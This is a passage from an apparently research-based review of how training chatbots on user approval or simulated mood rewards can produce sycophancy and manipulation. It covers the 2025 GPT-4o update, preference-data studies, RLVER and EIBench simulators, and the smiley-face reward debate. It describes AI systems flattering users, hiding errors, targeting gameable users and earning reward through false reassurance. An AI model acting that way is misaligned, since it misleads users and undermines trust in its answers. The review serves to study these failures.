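The study's abstract gives somewhat different figures for purchases, 35.8% for the neutral assistant and 62.3% for the manipulative one, but the gap is large either way. A hidden aim was enough to raise the rate of harmful choices, and adding the list of tactics did not raise it further.

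Sabour and colleagues told the assistant to manipulate people, so their experiment doesn't test whether training on thumbs-up ratings would lead it to do so. The participants' choices were also hypothetical, and people may be easier to talk into buying a fitness tracker when they aren't paying for it. But the experiment may understate how easily people can be manipulated, because the researchers screened out those with mental or physical health conditions, who may be easier to sway and are closer to the users that the simulated therapist learned to target.

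The helpfulness ratings are more relevant to training. For purchases, people found the neutral assistant helpful more often than the manipulative ones, so a reward based on their ratings would have favoured it. Some also mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked (13% of those whose assistant had only a hidden aim and 29% of those whose assistant also used the tactics). For emotional problems, people rated the neutral assistant and the one with only a hidden aim almost equally, so the reward would hardly have favoured honest help. However, neither manipulative assistant was trying to be liked, whereas a model trained on thumbs-up learns whatever earns the best rating.

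## User approval as a reward: the GPT-4o update and studies of what people rate highly

In April 2025, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users to the rewards it used to train an update to GPT-4o. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

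### How the GPT-4o update went wrong

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects how the model behaves. The new signal was useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

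An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. The primary signal scores an honest reply at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while the signal from user ratings scores them at 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings have weight w and the primary signal has the rest, the totals are

honest: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w,

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w.

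The flattering reply gets the higher total reward when w is above one third. Training therefore favours the honest reply at w = 0.3 and the flattering reply at w = 0.4, even though neither signal's score for either reply has changed. OpenAI has not published the weights it actually uses.

OpenAI hasn't shown how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. The update also changed ChatGPT's memory and added more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI wrote that each "may have played a part", that user ratings had "likely" amplified the shift, and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. To separate these causes, OpenAI would have had to train and compare versions with and without the ratings, but it reported no such comparison.

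OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. Its offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI then gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

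The A/B test was a weak check because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which partly measured what the system had been trained to improve. Kuaishou's test of its video questionnaire had the same problem. The testers' unease was the main evidence that didn't depend on users' approval, and OpenAI gave it less weight than the A/B test.

After two days of monitoring the full release, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, to give testers' impressions more weight, and to block a release over problems such as deception even when A/B tests look good.

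These promises concern the checks. OpenAI addressed the reward itself in its first post that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That would help with flattery that people soon tire of. It would still reward the model for producing a state of mind in the user, though, and Bob would remain satisfied as a conspiracy theorist for years. In August 2025, in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, OpenAI wrote that it cared more about whether people got done what they came to do than about how long they stayed, and that it also looked at whether they came back. Return visits are a poor test for sycophancy if flattery is one reason people return.

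The GPT-4o update can seem to prove three claims that are not equally well supported: that people prefer flattering answers, that training on their preferences produces such answers, and that users are worse off as a result.

### Do people prefer flattering answers?

In the main experiment of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers told one version to treat the person's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified. People rated the quality of the agreeable version's answers 9% higher and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. They also rated their trust in its ability 8% higher and in its morals 9% higher, so a reward for trust would have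 favoured it too.

People did not seem to recognise the agreement as flattery. They described the agreeable chatbot as objective, fair or unbiased about as often as people described the critical one that way. But the critical chatbot treated whatever people did as morally unacceptable, which few people would want, so preferring the agreeable one doesn't mean preferring flattery to balanced advice.

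Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They had 500 people briefly discuss a personal situation with three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o: a sycophantic one, a neutral one and one that challenged them. GPT-4o tends to validate people even without instructions to do so, so the researchers used a second pass to remove validating language from the neutral version's replies. Asked which version they most wanted to keep talking to, 54.6% of people chose the sycophantic one. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

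People also don't seem to want as much flattery as possible. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had about 1,500 people make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. Before some decisions, people talked to a chatbot that imitated ordinary consumer products, and before others they talked to one that was also instructed to make them feel confident in the choice they were leaning toward. They rated the second chatbot slightly less useful (by 0.07 points out of 5) and less enjoyable (by 0.03). They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though that difference could be due to chance.

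The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, so this doesn't show that people would prefer one that never flattered them. The decisions were also mostly impersonal, and people may want information when choosing between savings and shares but support after falling out with a friend. The experiments are good evidence that many people prefer agreement when they discuss their personal lives, but they give no reason to think that adding more flattery always increases approval.

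### What users approve of in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, the study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looks at approval outside the laboratory. It considers a person *disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript rarely reveals what someone values, so the researchers measured *disempowerment potential*, meaning the chance that a conversation could have one of these effects. A doctor has this kind of potential over a patient without necessarily doing any harm. The researchers rated three forms of it as none, mild, moderate or severe:

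| | What the rating looks for | A severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI could leave the user with false beliefs | It confirms a delusion about a government plot |
| Value judgement distortion | The user hands moral judgements to the AI | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance |
| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions that depend on values | The user leaves decisions in many areas of life to the AI |

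They sampled 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. One language model filtered out those with little relevance, such as purely technical requests, and a stronger one rated the rest. On a test set, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, so the two could still have disagreed often.

Severe cases were rare. Severe reality distortion potential, the most common of the three forms, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate cases were more common and varied by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one form, compared with under 1% of those on software. Reality distortion came mostly from the model sycophantically validating what users already believed, and less often from the model making things up. Users usually asked for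 the validation and then built on it.

To measure approval, the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three forms, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. The pattern was similar within each domain, which suggests it isn't just a result of personal conversations attracting kinder ratings than failed computer code.

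Among conversations with signs of actual disempowerment, not just the potential for it, those with evidence of distorted actions or value judgements had much lower approval than average. For example, some users sent a message that Claude wrote for them and then regretted it, in some cases because it didn't sound like them. The low approval is partly a result of the method, since the researchers often identified these cases by the user's regret. But approval was still above average where users had come to hold false beliefs and in some cases acted on them. Most of these users kept their false beliefs even when they had lost money or damaged a relationship.

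So ratings can reflect a harm only if the user notices it in time, and a user who regrets a message a week later will probably not go back to change the rating. The evidence is also limited because each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

The same study tested whether a reward model would favour disempowering replies, as users did. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit such replies, such as a claim that the user wants confirmed. For each prompt, they sampled up to 32 replies from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more replies gives the reward model's scoring more influence over the result, so if it favoured disempowering replies, their share should have risen with the number of replies.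 The share of disempowering replies hardly changed as the number sampled grew.

This reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, did not reproduce the bias in users' raw ratings. It didn't correct the problem either, even on prompts where better replies were available. However, the grader used to identify disempowering replies was sometimes inconsistent for no apparent reason, which could hide a small effect.

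### Does training on preferences produce flattery?

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of sycophancy in the human judgements that developers use to train models. Because agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophancy, they recorded both how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. A language model did the grading, and it matched human verdicts about 92% of the time on two sets of examples.

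They applied this to three public datasets of human preferences. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, paid workers picked the more helpful of two replies. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public chose between replies from different models. In Community Alignment, the raters came from five countries so that the data would capture differences in values.

| | Preferred reply agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less | Gap |
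|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% |

Leaving out the ties, people picked the more agreeable reply about 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in the last. The formula from the first section turns these into a lead in reward. For HH-RLHF it is

ln(35.5 / 24.9) ≈ 0.35,

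and for Community Alignment about 0.10. These are small leads, and the more agreeable reply may often have won because it was better in other ways. But a small lead can still matter, because training that optimises hard will take it whenever two replies are otherwise equal.

The preference for agreement also varies widely with the kind of claim. When the user was right about a fact, people preferred the more agreeable reply by about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, which is appropriate. When the user made an invalid claim about morals or a relationship, the margin was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple story that human feedback teaches models to flatter. That seems right on average, but the results for personal advice are less reassuring, since Chatbot Arena voters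 strongly preferred agreement with people who were wrong. The contrast with Community Alignment suggests that developers can reduce the problem by changing whom they ask and what they ask them to judge.

In a second experiment, the same researchers did train a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with an automated judge in place of human raters. They chose 20 appealing values, such as empathy and supportiveness, and had a language model write the judge's scoring instructions for each. The instructions for social harmony rewarded the model for avoiding contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong. For each value, they also trained a version of the model using scoring instructions that favoured the opposite.

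After 1,000 training steps, the models rewarded for the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models rewarded for the opposite values and 37.9% for a model with a neutral judge. The models rewarded for a value did this more often than those rewarded for its opposite in all 20 cases, and the average gap grew from 0.3 points at step 10 to 3 points at the end. But the researchers had searched for values that would produce sycophancy, and when they picked 20 at random, the effects went in both directions. The experiment shows that models can learn flattery from a reward without anyone asking for it, but the effect was modest even with values chosen to produce it.

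In an older and widely cited study of errors that raters miss, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people a few minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. After RLHF the model was no more accurate, but people accepted its wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 on programming problems. A later review of the code, *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?* (2025), attributed much of this to bugs that made the training unrealistic. After fixing one of the experiments, the reviewers did not find the effect. The 2024 figures are no longer good evidence that training on approval teaches models to mislead people, but the concern remains because the simulated booking assistant also learned to hide errors that users couldn't see.

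Some sycophancy has little to do with the reward. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. This fits OpenAI's remark that memory sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse. A model can therefore pass a sycophancy test that includes no user profiles and still flatter users when its context contains information about them.

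Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, but there was no significant upward trend after 2024. Steady pressure from user approval should have produced such a trend. Developers may be correcting for the pressure, or users may already have about as much agreement as they want. Overall, the evidence moderately supports the claim that preference training produces flattery. The GPT-4o update and the simulated thumbs-up experiments suggest that this can happen quickly when ratings are weighted heavily, while the preference data suggest that the ordinary pressure is weak and depends on the topic.

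### Are users worse off?

The experiments that bear on this compare sycophantic chatbots with different things, which explains much of their apparent disagreement:

| | Compared with | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | A chatbot that treats the user as in the wrong | People felt more in the right and were less willing to make amends |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | A neutral chatbot | Lower satisfaction with social contact, but no difference in time spent with others or well-being |
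| Conlon and Schwardmann | No chatbot | Decisions moved away from initial leanings, and answers became more accurate |

The published version of the first study, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, people discussed their own conflicts with a chatbot. Those who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a 7-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. In the other two, people imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and read a single reply. The effects were larger, at 1.6 to 2.1 points for feeling in the right and 1.0 to 1.3 for willingness to make amends. Neither a warm tone nor telling people that the reply came from a human made a significant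 difference to these results.

The study also found that, across 11 models from 2025 or earlier, the model sided with the user in 51% of cases where Reddit users had ruled against that person. When users asked for general advice, the models endorsed what they had done or planned to do far more often than human advisers, who did so 39% of the time.

These are large effects for one conversation, but they are hard to interpret as harm. The researchers asked what people intended to do, not whether they later apologised. The real conflicts were ambiguous by design, so some people may have been right not to apologise. The study also had no group that talked to no chatbot, so it can't show how much the agreeable version raised people's confidence and how much the critical one lowered it. Ibrahim and colleagues ran a related test with 1,099 people and a neutral chatbot for comparison. A single sycophantic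 conversation did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Those outcomes aren't quite the same, but the result suggests that the critical chatbot caused part of the difference in the first study.

The main study lasted three weeks and included 1,364 people. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal topics, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, that the researchers chose because validation might do damage. People with the sycophantic version felt better after each conversation and were more inclined to act on its advice than those with the neutral one. By the end, they were nearly as likely to turn to it for advice as to close friends and family. They also rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group.

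Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the lower satisfaction to people comparing the chatbot with the other people in their lives. The neutral group felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13 points, and a statistical analysis linked the narrower gap to the lower satisfaction. If this explanation is right, social contact became less satisfying because the chatbot seemed almost as understanding as friends and family, not because friends and family seemed less understanding.

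Of the study's four main outcomes, only the preference for advice from the chatbot over advice from people changed significantly. The sycophantic version did not reduce people's intellectual humility, make them feel less understood by others or lead them to rate themselves more favourably than the average person. Satisfaction with social contact was an exploratory measure, although the researchers had registered it in advance. There was also no difference in well-being, so the good feeling after each conversation did not lead to a measurable improvement. Three weeks may be too short for larger effects to appear in either direction.

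Conlon and Schwardmann found that an ordinary, mildly sycophantic chatbot can still help. They first asked people which way they were leaning on each decision, then compared the final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. Compared with not talking to a chatbot, talking to one brought the two groups closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. On tasks with a correct answer, it reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers they surveyed, 82% had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would drive the groups further apart.

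The likely reason is that the chatbot informed people as well as flattering them. About 62% of the arguments it raised supported the person's leaning, and some of the rest were probably new to the person. With the more sycophantic version, the supporting share rose to 77%, and the two groups' choices moved only 0.03 standard deviations closer, which could be chance. People also became more certain of their answers than with the ordinary chatbot, while their accuracy seemed to improve less. So sycophancy did some harm, but at its usual level the benefit of the information outweighed it. The conversations lasted about three minutes and few of the decisions touched on anyone's self-image, so the harm could outweigh the benefit in a quarrel or a discussion of political beliefs.

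For someone deciding whether to use a chatbot at all, the relevant comparison is with no chatbot, and that evidence is fairly encouraging for everyday decisions. Training on approval selects among possible chatbots, so for training the comparison with a less sycophantic chatbot matters more. In the decision tasks, people slightly preferred the less sycophantic version, which also helped them more, so rewarding approval would have favored the more helpful version. In conversations about personal life, most people preferred the sycophantic version, although after three weeks they were no better off with it and perhaps slightly worse off.

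## Chatbots rewarded for a simulated user's mood

A developer could try to reward a system for how a user feels, rather than for what the user thinks of a reply, as recorded by a thumbs-up. Researchers were arguing about this idea two decades before anyone trained a chatbot that way.

### The dispute over smiling faces

To make very intelligent machines safe, Bill Hibbard (2001) suggested in *Super-intelligent Machines* that engineers first build simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then use the result as the reward for more intelligent machines. He preferred this to fixed rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, because rules are ambiguous and a clever enough machine might look for loopholes.

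He saw some of the dangers himself. A machine that maximised average happiness might gain from the deaths of unhappy people. One that valued human company might force itself on people, so he suggested rewarding it when people wanted to be with it, which would lead it to attract them instead. (A companion chatbot with that reward would have a reason to make people dependent on it.)

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, objected that a machine could produce the signs of happiness without making anyone happy. He argued, in a message that Hibbard (2003) quotes, that vast numbers of tiny mannequins would satisfy the reward, and so would an imaginary drug called "euphoride". The machine would seem to work well until it had the power to make such things. A later version of the objection replaced the mannequins with microscopic pictures of smiley faces.

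Hibbard (2006) replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than a human, and such pictures would not fool it. He had also revised the proposal in 2004 so that the recogniser would never stop learning. One process would learn to recognise people and their happiness, and would be rewarded when those people agreed with it. Another would learn how to act, and would be rewarded for the happiness the first process detected. In *Reply to AIRisk*, he added that reinforcement learning does not depend on any particular recognition algorithm.

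Yudkowsky's essay *Magical Categories* answers that accuracy on familiar examples isn't enough. Photographs labelled "smile" or "not a smile" fit both a rule that counts microscopic smiley faces and one that excludes them, since none of the photographs shows such a face. People know which rule they want because of values that the labels don't contain. Even a perfect recogniser of human smiles would not be enough, because a powerful machine could wire people's faces into a permanent smile, whereas a weak one can get smiles only by pleasing them.

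The argument about permanent smiles is stronger because it doesn't require the recogniser to make a mistake. One commenter on the essay thought the smiley faces were a poor example and suggested a drug in the water supply that made everyone content. That is close to the error Hibbard eventually admitted in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), where he wrote that the machine would increase its reward by modifying people to be easier to satisfy. He considered the smiley-face argument moot after that.

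Both men came to think that the 2001 proposal fails, for different reasons. A machine that builds mannequins fakes the evidence of happiness, while one that modifies people has the incentive to influence them that Bob and the conspiracy theories illustrated. A chatbot can't build mannequins, but if its user is simulated, it is rewarded for signs of happiness when no person is happy.

### How RLVER trains a chatbot

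In *RLVER*, from the Chinese company Tencent, the reward is a simulated user's final emotion score on the scale from 0 to 100. The users come to the chatbot with their troubles, and a training conversation works as follows:

1. A language model invents a person from a few character traits and sample remarks, then invents a problem for them, such as how to break up with a partner. The description includes the kinds of reply that will raise or lower this person's mood.
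2. The person also gets a hidden intention, which the simulated user pursues but must not reveal.
3. After each reply from the chatbot, the simulator works out what the reply was trying to express, whether it fits the hidden intention, and what the user now thinks and feels. It then changes the emotion score by up to 10 points in either direction.
4. The simulated user answers in a mood that matches the score. At 100 the user says thank you and goodbye, and at a very low score the user gives up.
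5. The conversation lasts at most eight or ten turns.

The chatbot is told that it is talking to a friend and that its goal is to improve the friend's mood "or to make your relationship with them closer". Whether a reply is true or would solve the problem affects the reward only through the simulated mood.

The 500 training scenarios are spread fairly evenly across eight hidden intentions. Some favour honesty, such as the 66 scenarios in which the user wants a critical analysis of what went wrong and the 66 in which the user wants help with self-reflection. But in 57 the user wants praise, and in 66, or 13% of the total, the user wants the chatbot to agree that they are not at fault. The simulator's instructions for scoring a reply don't include checking whether the user is at fault. In the thumbs-up experiments of Williams and colleagues, a model learned to treat gameable users differently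 even when they made up only 2% of users. *RLVER* trains the chatbot to work out what each user secretly wants, which it would also need to know to decide whom to flatter.

The researchers started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. The best version wrote out its reasoning before each reply. They tested it on 100 new scenarios of the same kind, and on "chit-chat", in which the simulated users want ordinary conversation:

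| | Before training | After training | GPT-4o (March 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support, average score | 13.3 | 79.2 | 79.9 |
| Conversations that reached 100 | 2% | 42% | 51% |
| Conversations that ended below 10 | 76% | 9% | 4% |
| Chit-chat, average score | 37.8 | 62.1 | 80.9 |
| Conversations that reached 100 | 27% | 52% | 74% |
| Conversations that ended below 10 | 58% | 30% | 17% |

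The small model caught up with a much larger commercial one on emotional support. In chit-chat, it gained only about a third as many points and stayed well behind. Much of what it learned therefore seems specific to comforting people.

The model used more praise and empathy as training progressed. Advice and analysis of the user's problem stayed rare, even though 184 of the 500 training users wanted advice, a critical analysis or an explanation of other people's behaviour. *RLVER* treats advice as a low-effort shortcut that the reward discourages. Its appendix suggests a less favourable explanation, that the standard simulated user may respond well to general encouragement even when that user wanted something else.

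The researchers also built a stricter simulator whose mood improved only when the chatbot addressed the hidden intention. It responded well to 33.1% of supportive replies, against 52.4% for the standard simulator. Models trained with the strict simulator did worse, even when it was also used to test them. Among models that reasoned before replying, they scored 44.7, against 59.6 for those trained with the standard simulator. This is probably because a weak model rarely improved the strict simulator's mood and so had little to learn from. Even so, developers who choose a simulator by the scores it produces will choose the one that is easier to please.

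### Whether the reward is verifiable

The name stands for "reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards". Researchers usually call a reward verifiable when a program can check the answer, as with a sum or a piece of code. Here the score is instead a language model's estimate of how an invented person would feel. The simulator answers a fixed series of questions before it changes the score, which makes the score more consistent and lets people read the reasons for it.

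By default, the same model, DeepSeek-V3, plays the user in both training and testing, so a higher score may only mean that the chatbot has learned which replies DeepSeek-V3 scores highly. As evidence against this, *RLVER* reports that the higher scores did not simply come from longer replies. That rules out only one shortcut, since a chatbot could also praise users more without making its replies longer.

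The main evidence for the simulator's validity comes from *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which introduced it as a test for existing chatbots. The paper reports a correlation of 0.82 between the simulator's emotion scores and the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure how understood and accepted a client feels. DeepSeek-V3 filled in the questionnaire instead of a client, using the inner thoughts that the simulator had written for the simulated user. The correlation therefore shows only that the simulator's scores are consistent with the thoughts it wrote.

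The scores had a similar correlation (0.79) with ratings of how natural, attentive and emotionally close the conversations were. DeepSeek-V3 gave those ratings too, using criteria written by another language model. Replacing the simulator was a more useful check. When GPT-4o or one of two versions of Gemini 2.5 played the user, the ranking of ten chatbots stayed much the same, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.94. The result therefore doesn't depend on one model's quirks, though language models may well share some.

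Zhang and colleagues also asked four people to judge, at 100 points in conversations, whether the user's mood should rise or fall. On average they agreed with the simulator 85.3% of the time, more often than they agreed with each other (78.5%). This is decent evidence that the simulator gets the direction of mood changes right, but little evidence about their size. The four people were also guessing how somebody else would feel.

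*EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark with simulated users, comes closer to an independent test with real people. People talked to pairs of unnamed chatbots, following the same scenarios as the simulator, and chose the one that handled the situation better. They made more than 4,000 such judgements on 15 models. The human ranking had a correlation of 0.82 with the ranking from the Qwen3-Max simulator and 0.70 with the ranking from the DeepSeek-V4-Pro simulator.

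Those figures leave out each simulator's own model, because both models ranked much higher when they also played the user. Qwen3-Max came third of the 15 by its own scores and eleventh by DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came second by its own scores and tenth by Qwen3-Max's. People ranked two Gemini models first and second, while the main simulator ranked them fourth and eighth. People apparently favored them because Gemini often spoke as if it and the user were on the same side, which the simulators missed.

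The human test supports the use of simulators to compare existing chatbots. Training puts more strain on a simulator, as it does on a survey question. Zhu and colleagues trained two models with Qwen3-Max as the user, and then tested them with both simulators:

| | Gain with the training simulator | Gain with the other simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model | 44.8 | 40.3 |
| 32-billion-parameter model | 25.3 | 13.1 |

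The smaller model kept 90% of its gain when the simulator changed, but the larger one kept only about half. The rest of the larger model's gain was probably specific to the simulator used in training. The people in the study compared only the 15 existing models, so their judgements don't show how much of either gain would remain with a human user.

### Two other ways to score feelings

Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, rewarded a system for how much better a user felt than they would have felt after a different reply. The system, LUSTER, helps people with tasks such as finding a restaurant. At each turn it writes several possible replies to the same message, and a simulated user reacts to each. A positive emotion counts as +1, a neutral one as 0 and a negative one as −1. The reward for a reply is

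(its score − the average score) / the standard deviation of the scores.

Suppose two replies leave the user neutral, one pleases them and one annoys them. The average is 0 and the standard deviation about 0.71, so the pleasing reply earns 1.41 and the annoying one −1.41. If all the replies produce the same emotion, the system learns nothing from that turn. It therefore gets no credit for a user who was going to be happy anyway and no blame for one who was going to be unhappy. (One of *RLVER*'s two training algorithms makes a similar comparison between whole conversations.)

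This comparison does not remove the reason to deceive. If the restaurant is full, three honest replies might each disappoint the user, while a fourth pleases them by claiming that the booking went through. The false reply earns 1.73 and each honest one −0.58. Only LUSTER's other reward, for completing the user's task by the end of the conversation, can discourage the lie, since a booking that doesn't exist presumably fails that test. The emotion reward covers only the next turn, so it gives the system no reason to change the user slowly. In automatic and human evaluations, Feng and colleagues found that using emotions improved task success and how users felt overall, but had mixed effects on how accurately the system expressed information. In the human conversations, the main differences came when the system had to recover from a misunderstanding, ask for clarification or end on a friendly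 note.

*EIBench* keeps two scores, one for the user's negative emotion and one for the state of the relationship, meaning how willing the user is to trust the model and keep talking. Both run from 0 to 100 and change after every reply. Each scenario has its own start, success and failure levels, and progress towards success counts as

(final level − starting level) / (success level − starting level), up to a maximum of 1.

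If the relationship starts at 20 and the success level is 50, ending at 35 earns 0.5, and ending at either 50 or 90 earns 1. Movement towards the failure level earns a negative score, calculated in the same way. The final reward is the average of the emotion and relationship scores.

The cap improves on *RLVER*, where more happiness always earns more reward. Once a chatbot has repaired a user's trust to a reasonable level, it earns nothing extra for raising that trust further. Training also uses the changes after individual replies to assign credit among them, but these adjustments add up to zero over a conversation, so they don't bring back a reward for going past the target. They matter a lot for learning, since without these turn-by-turn scores the smaller model finished at −4.9 instead of +22.4, on a scale from −100 to 100.

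In "Defense" scenarios, the user pressures the model, which has to hold a boundary and calm the user down. All 15 models scored below zero, meaning their users ended up in a worse state than they started in. Some models refused rigidly, and others wrote long, polite replies that avoided the point. Training raised the smaller model's score on these scenarios from −21.4 to +0.2.

Neither score measures whether the model held the boundary, so the apparent progress is uncertain. A model that gave in might please the user and score well, unless the user's profile specifies a different reaction. In the "Charm" scenarios, a quarter of the training set, the model starts a conversation with someone who has no relationship with it and is rewarded for building rapport. That may suit a game character, but the same reward would encourage a companion app to win over people who had not asked for company.

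### The cost of comfort

None of these scores measures whether the chatbot's claims are true. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested how making a model warmer affects its accuracy. They took chatbot replies from real conversations, had a language model make them warmer without changing the content, and trained five models to imitate the results. The models ranged from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o. They then asked each model questions about facts, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

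Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. (The abstract's range of 10 to 30 points describes larger gaps than this average.) The increase depended on what else the user wrote:

| What the message contained | Extra errors after warmth training (points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
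| The question and a false belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Warmth therefore reduced accuracy more when the user was sad or mistaken. To check whether training itself was the cause, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style. Those models were about as accurate as the originals, or more so. Telling models to be warm, without retraining them, had similar but weaker and less consistent effects.

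These models learned by imitation, without any reward for mood, so the study doesn't show that *RLVER* makes a chatbot less accurate. A mood reward might even teach a model to be warm only where warmth helps. But the tests in *RLVER* could easily have missed a loss of accuracy. *RLVER* reports that training barely changed the model's scores in mathematics (77.8 to 76.6), programming (26.7 to 28.0) and following instructions (70.4 to 68.6). The warm models also kept their scores on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge, apart from one drop in the smallest model. Their accuracy fell on open-ended questions, especially when the user was sad or mistaken. The *RLVER* models are public, so anyone could ask them the same questions.

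Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, studied whether chatbots hold back criticism of what people have done. They showed seven models 200 Reddit posts about personal conflicts, each in two versions. One version asked the model to comment on the narrator's actions, and the other presented the post as a message from the user. Depending on the model, between 27.7% and 46.3% of the critical verdicts disappeared when the narrator was the user. Some of this drop may be because only the first version explicitly asked for an evaluation.

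Li and colleagues kept the user's message the same and added a note about how the user had been feeling lately. With the note, the models withheld criticism more often, on average by 12.9 percentage points if the user was lonely, 10.3 if distressed and 7.8 if joyful. Any mention of feelings therefore seems to soften the reply, and loneliness softens it most. The increase varied widely by model, from 17 to 25 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to much less for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Claude withheld criticism considerably more often when users described their distress themselves than when the same information came in a background note.

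Some lonely people who describe a quarrel need a judgment on it, although they may not want one straight away and holding back can be kind. The study covers only single replies, so it can't show whether the models would have raised the criticism later.

The study involved no training, but it is relevant to mood rewards because *RLVER*'s emotional-support users are people with troubles, the group the models already criticized least. If a simulated user's mood falls after criticism, the reward will strengthen that tendency. It could do so without teaching the model to agree. When Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with 400 posts stating unpopular opinions, negative feelings generally made the models less likely to endorse the user's view outright and more likely to take no position, for instance by moving the conversation to a broader and safer theme. GPT-4o avoided taking a position,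 rather than disagreeing, 63 percentage points more often when the user was angry than when it had no information about the user's feelings. A sycophancy test that counted only agreement would have missed this change.

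## Proposals for removing the reason to manipulate

Shortening the horizon, penalizing shifts in people's preferences and using a judge to filter the training data each left systems some way to gain by manipulating people. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a more thorough remedy: calculating the reward as if the person's mind had developed without the system's influence, so that the system gets no reward for changing it.

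### Leaving the person's change out of the reward

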